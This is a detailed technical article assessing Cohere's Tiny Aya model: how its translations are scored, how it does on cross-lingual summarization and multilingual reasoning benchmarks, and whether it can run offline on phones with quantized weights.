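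Cohere claims at most that Tiny Aya has the best average translation quality for its size across the languages Cohere chose. The abstract qualifies the claim with "with just 3.35B parameters", and the documentation with "across 70 languages". Cohere compared the model with others of similar size, including Mistral's Ministral 3B and models in the 4-billion-parameter class, and claimed especially strong gains in African languages. The abstract and documentation give no scores and name no competitors, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

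### How to score a translation

The cheapest method compares a translation with a reference, a version written by a human translator. One such metric, chrF, which Maja Popović proposed in 2015, counts the character sequences that the two texts share:

1. A program splits both texts into overlapping sequences of one character, then two, and so on up to six, ignoring spaces.
2. For each length, it computes precision, the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation.
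3. It averages each over the six lengths to get P and R, then combines them:

chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Researchers usually set β to 2, which gives recall more weight than precision.

Suppose the reference is the Swahili word "ninakupenda", which means "I love you". One system writes "nakupenda", a common shorter form with the same meaning. Another writes "anakupenda", which means "he or she loves you". The reference has ten pairs of neighbouring letters. "Nakupenda" has eight pairs, all of them in the reference, so its precision for pairs is 8/8 and its recall is 8/10. "Anakupenda" has nine pairs, of which eight match, so its precision is 8/9 and its recall is also 8/10. Over all six lengths, the results are:

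| Translation | Meaning | P | R | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nakupenda | I love you | 100% | 75.4% | 79.3 |
| anakupenda | He or she loves you | 85.9% | 75.4% | 77.3 |

The correct translation loses more than 20 points for omitting two optional letters, and scores only two points higher than the wrong one. Swahili verbs can mark subject, tense and object, so a single letter can change who loves whom. Many low-resource languages also lack a standard spelling, which makes character matching less reliable. The reference translations can also be wrong. Researchers have found inaccuracies in FLORES, a widely used test set, for some African languages.

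Learned metrics such as xCOMET and CometKiwi are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. They can recognize a correct paraphrase, but people have rated few translations in languages like Wolof, so the metrics have little training data there. They can also fail badly in languages with plenty of data. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects sentences that translation systems get wrong. A learned metric that works without a reference translation gave the correct human translations 60.4 points, a lower score than any of the 29 systems received, including Tiny Aya. People who rated a sample ranked the human translations first.

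An accurate translation can also fail because its tone is wrong. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) describes a line of Indonesian film dialogue that Google Translate translated into Korean. The translation's CometKiwi score was in the top quarter, but it met only 2 of the 23 criteria for that line because it sounded cold in a scene that called for warmth.

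Many researchers now use a large language model to score translations. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), a Cohere paper on a later translation model, compares this method with human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. The AI judge agreed with people about which of two translations was better, or that they were equally good, 51.0% of the time, compared with 44.9% for xCOMET and 43.7% for an older metric based on text overlap. But when Cohere used an AI judge to train its model, translation got worse in a few low-resource languages, which the team attributes to the judge's weakness in those languages. The best automatic method is therefore least reliable in the low-resource languages where Tiny Aya most needs testing.

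Human rating remains the standard, but it needs people who are fluent in both languages. Haznitrama and Oh could not find such people for all their language pairs, so their raters saw only the translation. A Bengali speaker can judge whether a sentence sounds natural, but not whether it conveys what the Korean speaker meant. Zouhar and colleagues also point out that ratings from different rounds aren't comparable, so the old models have to be rated again with each new one.

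Professional translators and software often disagree about what counts as a translation error. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professionals mark the errors in 225 translated test items in nine European languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the professionals, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.55 and the translation-evaluation model xCOMET scored 0.28. Each language had only one professional, so the study couldn't measure how well professionals agree with each other.

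Test sets also get too easy. Kocmi and colleagues had people check one strong system's translations from two editions of WMT, an annual translation competition, in nine well-resourced languages. They found major errors in 15.8% of segments from the 2024 edition and 24.0% from the 2026 edition. In languages like French, a small lead on an older test may therefore reflect a metric's biases more than a difference in real errors.

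### Summarizing English news in 24 languages

One of the most detailed outside tests of Tiny Aya combines translation with summarization. Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, gave Tiny Aya Global and three other models 200 English news articles to summarize in 24 languages. All but Georgian are on Cohere's list. They compared three procedures:

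- **Summarize, then translate.** The model writes a summary in English and translates it.
- **Translate, then summarize.** The model translates the whole article, then summarizes the translation in the new language.
- **One step.** The model reads the English article and writes the summary directly in the other language.

An AI judge scored the summaries out of 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The table shows Tiny Aya's average over the four qualities in eight of the languages. Its average for ordinary English summaries was 4.56.

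| Language | Summarize, then translate | Translate, then summarize | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 4.49 | 4.48 | 4.61 |
| German | 4.26 | 4.23 | 4.25 |
| Hindi | 4.14 | 4.38 | 4.32 |
| Bengali | 3.87 | 3.94 | 4.03 |
| Thai | 3.96 | 3.72 | 3.96 |
| Burmese | 3.73 | 2.49 | 3.64 |
| Khmer | 4.22 | 1.74 | 4.45 |
| Georgian | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.62 |

The one-step procedure gave Tiny Aya its best score in 18 of the 24 languages, usually by a small margin. It also uses the least computation, since the model generates only one text.

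The model's internal states may help explain this. Ryu and colleagues converted the state at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In Tiny Aya, those words were mostly English in the middle layers. The target language began to appear around layer 28 and rose sharply at layer 35, and the content of the summary appeared in that language at about the same point. The model seems to translate and summarize together, so splitting the task into two steps doesn't match how it works and adds an intermediate text that could contain errors.

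Translating the article first gave very poor results in Khmer and poor ones in Burmese. The set-up probably made this worse, because Ryu and colleagues limited each of Tiny Aya's outputs to 1,024 tokens, and a full news article in Khmer may well need more. Qwen3.5-9B, which had a limit of 4,096, scored 4.16 in Khmer with the same procedure. Yet a cut-off article should still allow a readable summary of its opening, and the judge gave Tiny Aya's Khmer summaries only 1.88 for fluency, so the long translations may also have broken down, for example into repetition. Someone who needs a Khmer version of an English report would probably do better to ask Tiny Aya for a summary, or to translate the report a few paragraphs at a time.

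With the one-step procedure, Tiny Aya had the highest Khmer score of the four models. It beat Qwen3.5-9B, which is almost three times as large, by 4.45 to 4.23, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by a wider margin. In Burmese it came second, with 3.64 to Qwen3.5-9B's 4.09, while Qwen3.5-2B scored 1.32. These results are good evidence that Tiny Aya is unusually capable for its size in at least some smaller Asian languages. However, they depend on how well an AI judge knows Khmer. Qwen3.5-9B scored higher in Khmer on ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference, though Ryu and colleagues consider ROUGE unreliable for some low-resource languages.

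In most of the other languages, the larger Qwen model did better. Tiny Aya failed in Georgian with every procedure, which fits its weak grammar scores in other languages that are not on Cohere's list. Georgian also distorts the study's average for low-resource languages, which covers only Burmese, Khmer and Georgian. Without Georgian, Tiny Aya's one-step average for the group rises from 3.2 to 4.0.

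None of the 24 languages is from sub-Saharan Africa. A model can also leave whatever it can't translate out of a summary, so good summaries don't guarantee good translations.

### Film dialogue and deliberately hard sentences

Haznitrama and Oh tested ten systems on conversations adapted from film and television subtitles. The systems translated between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean without going through English. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the translations and also wrote a checklist for each line, covering meaning, intention and social fit, such as whether the Korean was polite enough for the listener.

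In six-turn conversations, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash met 92% to 94% of the criteria, while Tiny Aya met 47.2% and NLLB-200 met 45.0%. NLLB-200 is a translation-only model from 2022, and the version tested has 3.3 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as Tiny Aya. Tiny Aya's two-point lead is small, especially since its instructions described the scene and the two cultures, which is information NLLB-200 cannot use.

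The absolute scores may be too low, because the judge gave lower marks than the human raters in three of the four languages, by up to 18.8 points. Correcting for this still would not bring Tiny Aya near the larger models. These language pairs are also harder than pairs that include English, which have much more training data.

The benchmark by Zouhar and colleagues is harder still. Contributors submitted sentences that most current systems mistranslate, together with a correct translation and rules that describe the mistake. A system passes only if its translation satisfies every rule. One English sentence mentions "two new nurses" who share the men's 100-metre world record. Several leading systems broke the rule for that sentence by using a Czech word for nurse that implies women. The table shows selected results, with Google's Gemma 4 checking the translations against the rules.

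| System | Sentences passed | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 55.2 |
| TranslateGemma | 8.6% | 45.0 |
| HY-MT2 | 4.3% | 42.7 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 46.6 |
| NLLB-200 3.3B | 2.1% | 37.4 |
| Command A | 1.9% | 43.3 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 1.3% | 35.7 |

Tiny Aya passed the smallest share of test sentences of all 29 systems, but this doesn't mean it mistranslates 99% of ordinary sentences. Google Translate, which many people find useful, passed only 2.9%. The test can't reliably separate weak systems, because a gap of one percentage point is only a handful of sentences.

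General quality scores from AI judges are more informative there. Four of six judges rated Tiny Aya slightly above NLLB-200, and all six rated it well below Google Translate. Sara Rajaee, one of the benchmark's core authors, also co-wrote the Tiny Aya report, so there is no reason to suspect bias against the model.

In both studies, Tiny Aya translated about as well as a four-year-old translation model of the same size. This is respectable for a model that can also chat and answer questions, but most readers would take "state of the art" to mean something better.

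### The claim about African languages

Neither study properly tests Cohere's claim about African languages. Haznitrama and Oh included no languages from south of the Sahara. Zouhar and colleagues' full collection has 3,456 examples, of which 40 involve Hausa and 10 involve Yoruba, and they report only overall averages for each system.

The claim is still plausible. Tiny Aya is better than Qwen3-4B at reading African languages, and a model that understands Hausa poorly can't translate it well. But writing is harder than reading, and *AfriGuard* gave Tiny Aya's answers in African languages low scores for language quality. Even if Tiny Aya translates better than other general models of its size, it may be too weak for an important letter or a medical leaflet.

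Other developers have adapted Tiny Aya to translate African languages. AfriScience-MT's *tiny_aya_global-lora-r4-eng-nso* translates scientific text from English into Northern Sotho, with a chrF of 51.1, and *tiny_aya_global-lora-r4-lug-eng* does the same from Luganda into English, with a chrF of 45.8. These scores don't show which language the model handles better, because chrF isn't comparable across target languages. Each adapter adds about 2 million parameters, less than a tenth of a percent of the model. Cohere lists neither language as supported, so a small amount of extra training seems to make Tiny Aya usable beyond its official languages.

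Tiny Aya also has more specialized competitors. Tether AI Research's *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM-4B* belongs to a family of translation models that cover 19 African languages and have 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. On FLORES, the three sizes scored 0.594, 0.607 and 0.614 respectively using SSA-COMET, a learned metric for African languages. The smallest model scored almost as high as the largest, although it has less than a quarter of Tiny Aya's parameters. Without Tiny Aya's scores on the same test, it is unclear whether a general model can match these specialized models in Hausa or Yoruba.

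### What has changed since February

Cohere now has a far better translation model than Tiny Aya, but it is also much larger. The company released North Small Translate in September 2026. Despite its name, the model is built on the 218-billion-parameter Command A+. According to Cohere's *Introducing North Small Translate* (2026), even a compressed version needs at least one Nvidia B200 or two H100s, which are data-centre chips.

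Much of North Small Translate's quality comes from choosing difficult training material. An early version of the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without major errors, so Kocmi and colleagues discarded the easy ones. For the rest, one AI model marked the errors in a draft and another corrected them, for up to ten rounds. The team then trained North Small Translate to favor the corrected version over its own draft. On the team's evaluation, this stage raised quality from 76.2% to 80.1%.

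North Small Translate scored 83.6 out of 100 on the 2026 WMT test, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. DeepL's commercial system scored 81.4, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 79.5, and Google Translate scored 68.2. Cohere ran these comparisons. The paper discloses that its lead author, Tom Kocmi, who also co-wrote the Tiny Aya report, helps organize the WMT competition. Cohere did not include Tiny Aya in the comparisons, though it describes Tiny Aya as part of the new model's lineage.

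Tiny Aya is clearly not the best translation system available, and Cohere never really claimed it was. The narrower claim, that it is the best of its size on average over Cohere's languages, is harder to settle because no outside group seems to have compared its translations with those of Ministral 3B or the 4-billion-parameter class in published work. Its near tie with NLLB-200 counts against the claim, but its Khmer and Burmese summaries suggest the claim could still be true for some of the smaller languages.

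North Small Translate has not replaced Tiny Aya in those languages. It covers about 50 languages and leaves out 20 of the 67 that Cohere lists for Tiny Aya, including Khmer, Lao, Burmese and all ten from sub-Saharan Africa.

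## Reasoning in many languages

A model can translate a word problem correctly without being able to solve it. Solving one in Swahili can involve three abilities:

- **Understanding the question.** The model works out what the Swahili text describes and asks.
- **Answering correctly.** It reaches the right result and gives it in Swahili.
- **Reasoning in the language.** It also writes its intermediate steps in Swahili.

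Suppose the question is how many eggs Amina has left after she buys three trays of 12 and breaks five. One model works this out in English and replies in Swahili that 31 eggs are left. It has the first two abilities but not the third. Another model reasons in fluent Swahili but misunderstands the question, reading the word for "breaks" as "buys", and answers 41.

Writing out the steps in a reasoning trace makes the problem easier. Once the model has written that three times 12 is 36, it only has to subtract five. Without the trace, it has to do the whole calculation before writing the first word of its answer.

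### The MGSM arithmetic test

The usual test of reasoning in many languages is MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math). According to Inspect Evals' *MGSM*, it consists of 250 problems from GSM8K, an English collection of school word problems, translated into ten languages. Swahili is the only African one. For the Tiny Aya report, Cohere's researchers extended the test to many more languages and called the result GlobalMGSM. Mofakhami and colleagues used 35 of these languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Khmer and Wolof.

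Each answer is a number, so a program can check it without a human or AI judge, and guessing rarely works. As in the Belebele reading test, the questions are the same in every language. But a correct number doesn't show which language the model reasoned in. With only 250 questions, chance can move a score of 70% by almost six points either way, so small differences in a single language mean little.

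Good scores can also be fragile. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the digits in the questions and found that accuracy fell, with larger drops in low-resource languages. A model that has learned the method should be able to solve the same problem with new numbers, so some models may partly rely on problems they saw in training.

MGSM is now almost too easy for the strongest models. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, has archived its MGSM ranking. Even in Bengali, the lowest-scoring language in that ranking, the best model got 90.4% right. The test is still hard enough to be useful for models of Tiny Aya's size.

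### What Cohere claimed in February

At launch, Cohere made claims about Tiny Aya's mathematics as well as its translation. According to the site Future Ethics, the model advanced the state of the art among models its size for mathematical reasoning in West Asian and African languages.

Intelligibberish's *Cohere's Tiny Aya*, an anonymous blog post, gives figures for African languages on GlobalMGSM, a test of school arithmetic: 39.2% for Tiny Aya, 17.6% for Gemma 3 4B and 6.25% for Qwen3-4B. Even Tiny Aya got about three in five answers wrong. The post has no figure for Ministral 3B, one of the models Cohere compared Tiny Aya with, so Cohere is the only source for that comparison. The post's figures are plausible, because Qwen3-4B also did poorly on the reading test, scoring close to chance in several African languages.

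In the base model's card, Cohere Labs describes results on MGSM and similar tasks as "comparatively weaker" than those on writing and conversation, and says complex reasoning "remains challenging", particularly in lower-resource languages.

### How Tiny Aya learned to reason

In September 2026, Mofakhami and colleagues released two reasoning models built on Tiny Aya Base. Reasoning traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so the team first extended the base model's context length from 8K to 32K. It continued pretraining for 12,000 steps, with three 8K sequences for every 32K one. Then it fine-tuned the model on three kinds of examples:

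| Kind of example | Languages | Number |
|---|---|---|
| English questions with reasoning traces | 1 | about 2.2 million |
| Translated questions with reasoning traces | 44 | 286,388 |
| Ordinary instructions without traces | 67 | about 4.9 million |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the English traces. Cohere's Command A Translate translated a sample of them into the languages it supports, and DeepSeek-V3 handled the other languages. Translating long traces is expensive, and an error in one step can spoil everything after it, so the team aimed for no more than about 5,000 examples per language. The final model used far more in Arabic, French, German, Japanese and Korean, with between 21,035 and 25,506 examples each. Those five languages make up 40% of the translated examples. Polish had the fewest, with 2,913.

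After training on English reasoning alone, the model reasoned in the user's language only 12.8% of the time. Adding translated reasoning traces, which make up less than 4% of all the examples, raised this to 86.1%.

The ordinary instructions also helped, although they contain no reasoning. In a smaller experiment, the team kept translated reasoning at 10% of the mix and replaced some of the English reasoning with ordinary instructions. It then looked at MGSM languages in which the model had seen no reasoning traces. When the share of ordinary instructions rose from zero to 10%, accuracy rose from 49% to 67%, and in-language reasoning rose from 46% to 89%. The model had presumably learned from these examples to match the user's language, including when it reasoned. The best share was 20–30%. At around 40%, the model began to answer without reasoning first.

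Adding more English reasoning examples kept improving the model's mathematics, but for open-ended writing, a tenth of them worked as well as the full set. Mofakhami and colleagues conclude that a model can learn how to solve problems from one set of examples and which language to reason in from another. If so, developers don't need a full set of mathematics examples for every language. The fine-tuning also took fairly little compute, running for 40 hours on 32 H100 chips.

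The two models, En-Thinker and L2-Thinker, had the same base model and training examples. They differ only in their traces, and all of En-Thinker's were in English. ("L2 reasoning" is the team's term for in-language reasoning.) En-Thinker's model card includes a French riddle as a sample question: what gets bigger the more you take away from it? En-Thinker should work out in English that the answer is a hole, then reply in French. L2-Thinker should do both in French. Developers can turn off reasoning in either model to get an immediate answer.

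### Results outside English

Cohere's own researchers ran all the tests of these two models, and their lab also made the MGSM extension. They have released the models and the translated traces, so others can repeat the work.

Their main comparison model was Qwen3.5-4B, which usually reasons in English. They also tested a "forced" version, in which they started Qwen's reasoning trace with a phrase in the user's language. The table gives average scores out of 100 across all tested languages except English. The MGSM averages for L2-Thinker and forced Qwen are calculated from the results for each language.

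| Test | En-Thinker | L2-Thinker | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (MGSM) | 70.8 | 68.0 | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| Harder mathematics (PolyMath) | 18.6 | 11.1 | 39.8 | 27.6 |
| Open-ended writing (MIST-OEG) | 85.3 | 85.8 | 79.9 | 67.7 |
| Instruction following (Marco-Bench-MIF) | 52.8 | 50.7 | 23.8 | 33.8 |
| Physical knowledge (GlobalPIQA) | 72.3 | 70.7 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
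| Cultural knowledge (Macaron-MCQ) | 42.6 | 39.8 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

L2-Thinker reasoned in the user's language in 93.8% to 98.3% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 82.3% to 94.7% for Forced Qwen. When Qwen was only asked to think in the language of the prompt, it did so in at most 34% of cases.

Both Tiny Aya models beat Qwen on four of the six tests, and Qwen is clearly better at harder mathematics and physical knowledge. The averages hide large differences between languages. In the four tiers of web text that Mofakhami and colleagues use, the results for each language give these MGSM averages, again without English:

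| Tier | Languages | En-Thinker | L2-Thinker | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most web text) | 8 | 81.1% | 78.0% | 77.3% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 6 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 61.6% | 76.2% |
| 3 | 8 | 75.0% | 73.0% | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| 4 (least web text) | 12 | 58.3% | 55.2% | 31.2% | 16.4% |

In languages like German and Russian, forced Qwen scores highest of the four models. In the bottom tier, both Tiny Aya models score more than 20 points higher than either version of Qwen. En-Thinker's accuracy falls by 23 points from the top tier to the bottom, half as much as ordinary Qwen's does.

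The average over all six tests shows a similar pattern. Forced Qwen leads L2-Thinker by 61.5% to 58.8% in the top tier but trails it by more than 25% in the bottom one. L2-Thinker reasons in the user's language 99% of the time in the top two tiers and about 94% in the bottom two. Mistral's Magistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model trained to reason in several languages, does so 72% of the time in the top tier and 5% in the bottom.

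On the test's eight African languages, En-Thinker averages 51.8% and L2-Thinker 50.8%. Both are well above the 39.2% that Intelligibberish reports for the February model, but the blog doesn't list its languages, so the figures may not cover the same ones.

### Why Qwen's arithmetic scores look too low

The MGSM results probably understate how good Qwen3.5-4B is at mathematics. PolyMath has four levels of difficulty, and the easiest is equivalent to MGSM. The next level up, "medium", should therefore be harder than MGSM. These are the averages for the 13 languages other than English that both tests cover:

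| | MGSM | PolyMath, medium level |
|---|---|---|
| En-Thinker, 13 languages | 77.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 13 languages | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| En-Thinker, Thai | 78.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Thai | 35.1% | 68.8% |

En-Thinker does worse on the harder problems, as expected, but Qwen does better, and its score in Thai almost doubles. A model that can solve the harder problems in Thai should be able to do school arithmetic in Thai, so something else must be lowering its MGSM score. It may have given answers in a form that the checking program didn't recognize, or never reached an answer. The team found that many of forced Qwen's traces got stuck in loops. In one published example, ordinary Qwen, which was only asked to think in the user's language, repeats "Okay, done" while checking whether to add images, links, a smartphone or a tablet.

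A model that gets stuck is a problem for users, so Tiny Aya's shorter traces are an advantage. But a developer may be able to fix looping or answer format by changing the settings, which wouldn't help if Qwen couldn't do the arithmetic. The Burmese results are another reason for caution, because Qwen3.5-4B got only 4.5% on MGSM, although the older Qwen3-4B matched Tiny Aya on the reading test. Tiny Aya's lead is easier to believe in African languages, where it also did better on the reading test.

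### Harder mathematics

PolyMath gives more weight to difficult problems. Mofakhami and colleagues combined the three upper levels like this:

score = (2 × medium + 4 × high + 8 × top) / 14

The top level therefore counts for more than half of the result. The averages outside English are:

| Level | En-Thinker | L2-Thinker | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 51.1% | 36.9% | 72.8% |
| High | 27.0% | 15.0% | 51.1% |
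| Top | 6.3% | 2.6% | 25.9% |
| Combined score | 18.6% | 11.1% | 39.8% |

L2-Thinker is almost 29 points behind Qwen, mostly for reasons other than the language of the trace. En-Thinker is 21 points behind Qwen even though both reason in English on this test. Switching from English to in-language reasoning accounts for the other 7.5 points.

The team blames the larger gap on the lack of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Many reasoning models go through this stage, but the team trained Tiny Aya only on examples. M-Thinker-7B, a model about twice the size of Tiny Aya, had this training on mathematics in five languages. It scored 32.6% on PolyMath but only 30.0 on open-ended writing, where L2-Thinker scored 85.8. Reinforcement learning might therefore improve Tiny Aya's mathematics, but narrow training could damage what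 the model already does well.

The size of Qwen's lead is uncertain here too. Qwen scored only 24.6% in English, far below its average in other languages, even though the problems in those languages were translated from the English ones.

### Arguments for reasoning in the user's language

If En-Thinker is usually a little more accurate, the most convincing reason for Cohere to build L2-Thinker is that users can read its trace. Someone who speaks only Hausa can't check an English trace for mistakes, which matters most in areas like medicine.

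An example from Mofakhami and colleagues shows how this could help. A Korean user can't afford to travel to a wedding and wants to decline the invitation without mentioning money. L2-Thinker's trace, a few sentences in Korean, gives money as the reason for declining and leaves out the request not to mention it. The finished letter then cites an unexpected financial situation. GPT-4.1, which judged the answers, gave the letter 5 out of 7 for naturalness and 1 for following instructions. A Korean speaker who read the trace could see what went wrong and ask again.

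A reasoning trace can look sensible without showing how the model reached its answer, and its steps can be wrong. Cohere (2026) reports that a team in its mentoring programme taught Tiny Aya to divide its solutions into ideas, lemmas, sketches and final answers, but that this "didn't guarantee correct math".

Another argument is that translating a question into English, even internally, can lose some of its meaning. The wedding example doesn't support this. Magistral-Small reasoned mainly in English about the same request, and its trace correctly included the user's wish not to mention money. Its reply failed because it mixed Korean, English and German. One example with two different models can't settle the matter, but it shows that meaning can also get lost when a model reasons in the user's language.

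Mofakhami and colleagues also argue that a model may find local knowledge more easily in the local language, and they cite earlier research in which reasoning in the user's language helped with cultural questions. In their own tests, however, En-Thinker scored slightly higher than L2-Thinker, by 1.6 points on GlobalPIQA and by 2.8 on Macaron-MCQ, whose questions native speakers wrote about their own cultures. Of the 20 country versions of Macaron-MCQ, L2-Thinker did worse on 14, better on four and the same on two. The comparison is imperfect because En-Thinker reasoned in the user's language in 28.4% of GlobalPIQA cases despite its training. Still, these tests give little reason to expect better answers from L2-Thinker on local subjects.

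### How much accuracy it costs

Earlier researchers found that making a model reason in the user's language usually makes it less accurate, especially in low-resource languages. L2-Thinker mostly avoids this loss. It is within three points of En-Thinker on five of the six tests, and slightly ahead on open-ended writing. On the sixth test, PolyMath, its score is 40% lower than En-Thinker's.

The loss in harder mathematics may come from the training data. L2-Thinker had about 79,000 translated mathematics examples spread over 44 languages, compared with more than 660,000 in English, and the translations probably contain mistakes. More and better examples might shrink the gap. Forced Qwen's results also suggest that the loss isn't inevitable. Its MGSM average in the top-tier languages was almost 10 points higher than that of ordinary Qwen, whose language wasn't fixed, though part of that difference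 may come from whatever was lowering ordinary Qwen's scores.

The three abilities differ widely in Wolof. L2-Thinker had no Wolof reasoning examples, yet it reasoned in Wolof on 99.6% of the MGSM questions. It got 20.8% of the questions right, while En-Thinker, which reasoned mostly in English, got 17.2%. Changing the language of the trace made little difference to accuracy, so the main problem is probably that neither model understands the questions well enough. In Swahili, by contrast, L2-Thinker got 80.8% right.

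The 93% figure comes from a program that identified the main language of each trace, and no human checked whether the reasoning was clear or natural. The program may also have missed some successes. L2-Thinker's rate in Yoruba was only 52% on MGSM, but every other model also had a low rate in Yoruba, which suggests that the program has trouble recognizing the language.

The team put an English instruction before each question: "Think in the same language as the prompt." Mofakhami and colleagues warn that L2-Thinker may go back to reasoning in English without it. The people who most need reasoning in their own language are the least likely to know to type the English instruction, so app developers would have to add it for them.

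L2-Thinker is a better choice for a teacher whose pupils need to follow each step in Swahili, even though it is slightly less accurate. Someone who only wants the right answer to a difficult problem would do better with En-Thinker, or with Qwen3.5-4B if it handles their language well.

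## Running the model offline, and what its licence allows

A teacher who chooses one of these models may have only a phone and no reliable internet connection. In its documentation, Cohere calls Tiny Aya "designed to run locally on any device — including phones". Whether it really runs on a given phone depends on three things:

- **Memory:** the model has to fit alongside the operating system and other apps.
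- **Speed:** it should write at least as fast as people read.
- **Battery:** one charge should last for a useful number of answers.

### Whether it fits in memory

Developers usually store each parameter of a finished model in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that precision, Tiny Aya's 3.35 billion parameters take up 6.7 GB. Miranda and colleagues put the memory of a typical phone at 6 to 12 GB, so the 16-bit model won't fit on many phones. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 1.7 GB.

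4-bit files actually take up somewhat more than 4 bits per parameter, because they also hold the information needed to decode the compressed numbers and usually keep some parameters at higher precision. *Multilingual Tool Calling in 70+ Languages, On Device* (Bakunga, Mubiru and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-bit file for Tiny Aya Earth that takes up 2.14 GB, or about 5.1 bits per parameter.

The phone also needs room for the cache of keys and values. *Tiny Aya Global*, a page by the cloud company Vultr, lists 36 layers with four sets of keys and values each, so the cache takes about 74 KB per token at 16 bits. A full conversation of 8,192 tokens would need 0.6 GB if every layer kept the keys and values for every token, but the sliding windows reduce this to about 0.38 GB. Together, the model and cache need roughly 2.5 GB, not counting the app itself.

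Bakunga and colleagues report that their version runs on mid-range Android phones with 4 to 6 GB of memory. *Less Is More* (2026), a paper about building small models into a phone app, allows more memory relative to model size. It requires at least 8 GB for a 2.6 GB version of Gemma 4 and at least 4 GB for a 1 GB version of Gemma 3. By that standard, Tiny Aya would need more than 4 GB, so 6 GB is probably a realistic minimum, which rules out many of the cheapest phones.

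### How fast it can write

To write one token, the processor has to read almost all the parameters from memory. The time this takes sets a limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / model size

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. Miranda and colleagues give 26 to 63 GB per second for phones. The table uses both ends of that range and assumes a laptop with 100 GB per second.

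| Version of Tiny Aya | Size | Slower phone | Faster phone | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 6.7 GB | 3.9 tokens/s | 9.4 tokens/s | 14.9 tokens/s |
| 8-bit | 3.35 GB | 7.8 tokens/s | 18.8 tokens/s | 29.9 tokens/s |
| 4-bit file | 2.14 GB | 12.1 tokens/s | 29.4 tokens/s | 46.7 tokens/s |

Most people read English at around five tokens a second, so even the slower phone could keep up with a reader. But real devices run slower than these upper limits. *Offline AI Modules* (2026) tested three small models on a Jetson Orin NX, a compact computer board with a graphics processor. The 4-bit versions ran 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as the full-precision ones. By the formula, they should have run three times as fast, because their files were about a third of the size. Unpacking the compressed numbers probably takes up some of the time saved.

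Reading a long prompt is limited by computing power instead, because the processor can handle many tokens each time it reads the parameters. A model this size needs about 6.7 billion calculations per token. Miranda and colleagues give peak rates for phones of 2 to 6.5 trillion calculations a second. At those rates, a 2,000-token prompt would take two to seven seconds. It would take longer in practice, since phones rarely sustain their peak.

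Bakunga and colleagues measured a delay of under three seconds on their phones. Their app turns a spoken-style request, such as one to open a file, into a short structured command that other software can carry out. At 12 tokens a second, a 30-token command takes 2.5 seconds, which fits their measurement. But this result is little guide to the delay for long answers. On the slower phone, a reasoning model that writes a 2,000-token trace would take almost three minutes to begin its answer.

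Calculations like these can rule a phone out, but they can't guarantee that the model will work well on it. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026), which describes a system that builds small models for particular phones, found that a phone's specifications don't reliably predict how well a model will run. The system measures speed, peak memory and energy use on the phone itself for each combination of model, compression, software and processor.

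Battery life is the hardest of the three to estimate. Miranda and colleagues cite measurements of several joules per token for compressed models on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. If a phone used three joules per token and its battery held 18 watt-hours (64,800 joules), a full charge would produce 21,600 tokens, or about 70 answers of 300 tokens each. Phone chips may well be more efficient than a Raspberry Pi, but the phone also has to power its screen. Seventy answers would be enough for one person's occasional questions, but not for a class that shares one phone.

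### How quantization works

Quantization replaces precise numbers with a small set of whole numbers and a scale. In the simplest version, which Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, describe, the scale s for N bits is:

s = largest absolute value / (2^(N−1) − 1)

The program divides each parameter by s, rounds to a whole number and stores that. When the model runs, the program multiplies each stored number by s. Suppose the largest value in a group of four parameters is 0.70. With 4 bits, s is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. With 2 bits, s is 0.70 / 1 = 0.70.

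| Original | Stored in 4 bits | Recovered | Stored in 2 bits | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recovered numbers are close to the originals at 4 bits, but three of the four have disappeared at 2 bits. Developers normally give each small group of parameters its own scale, so that one unusually large number doesn't make the rest less accurate.

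Cohere published quantized files for Global, Earth, Fire and Water in GGUF, a format that many programs for running models on ordinary computers can read. Some GGUF quantization methods use calibration, which means running sample text through the model to find the parameters that matter most, then storing those more accurately. If the sample is all in English, parameters that matter mainly for Khmer may lose more precision.

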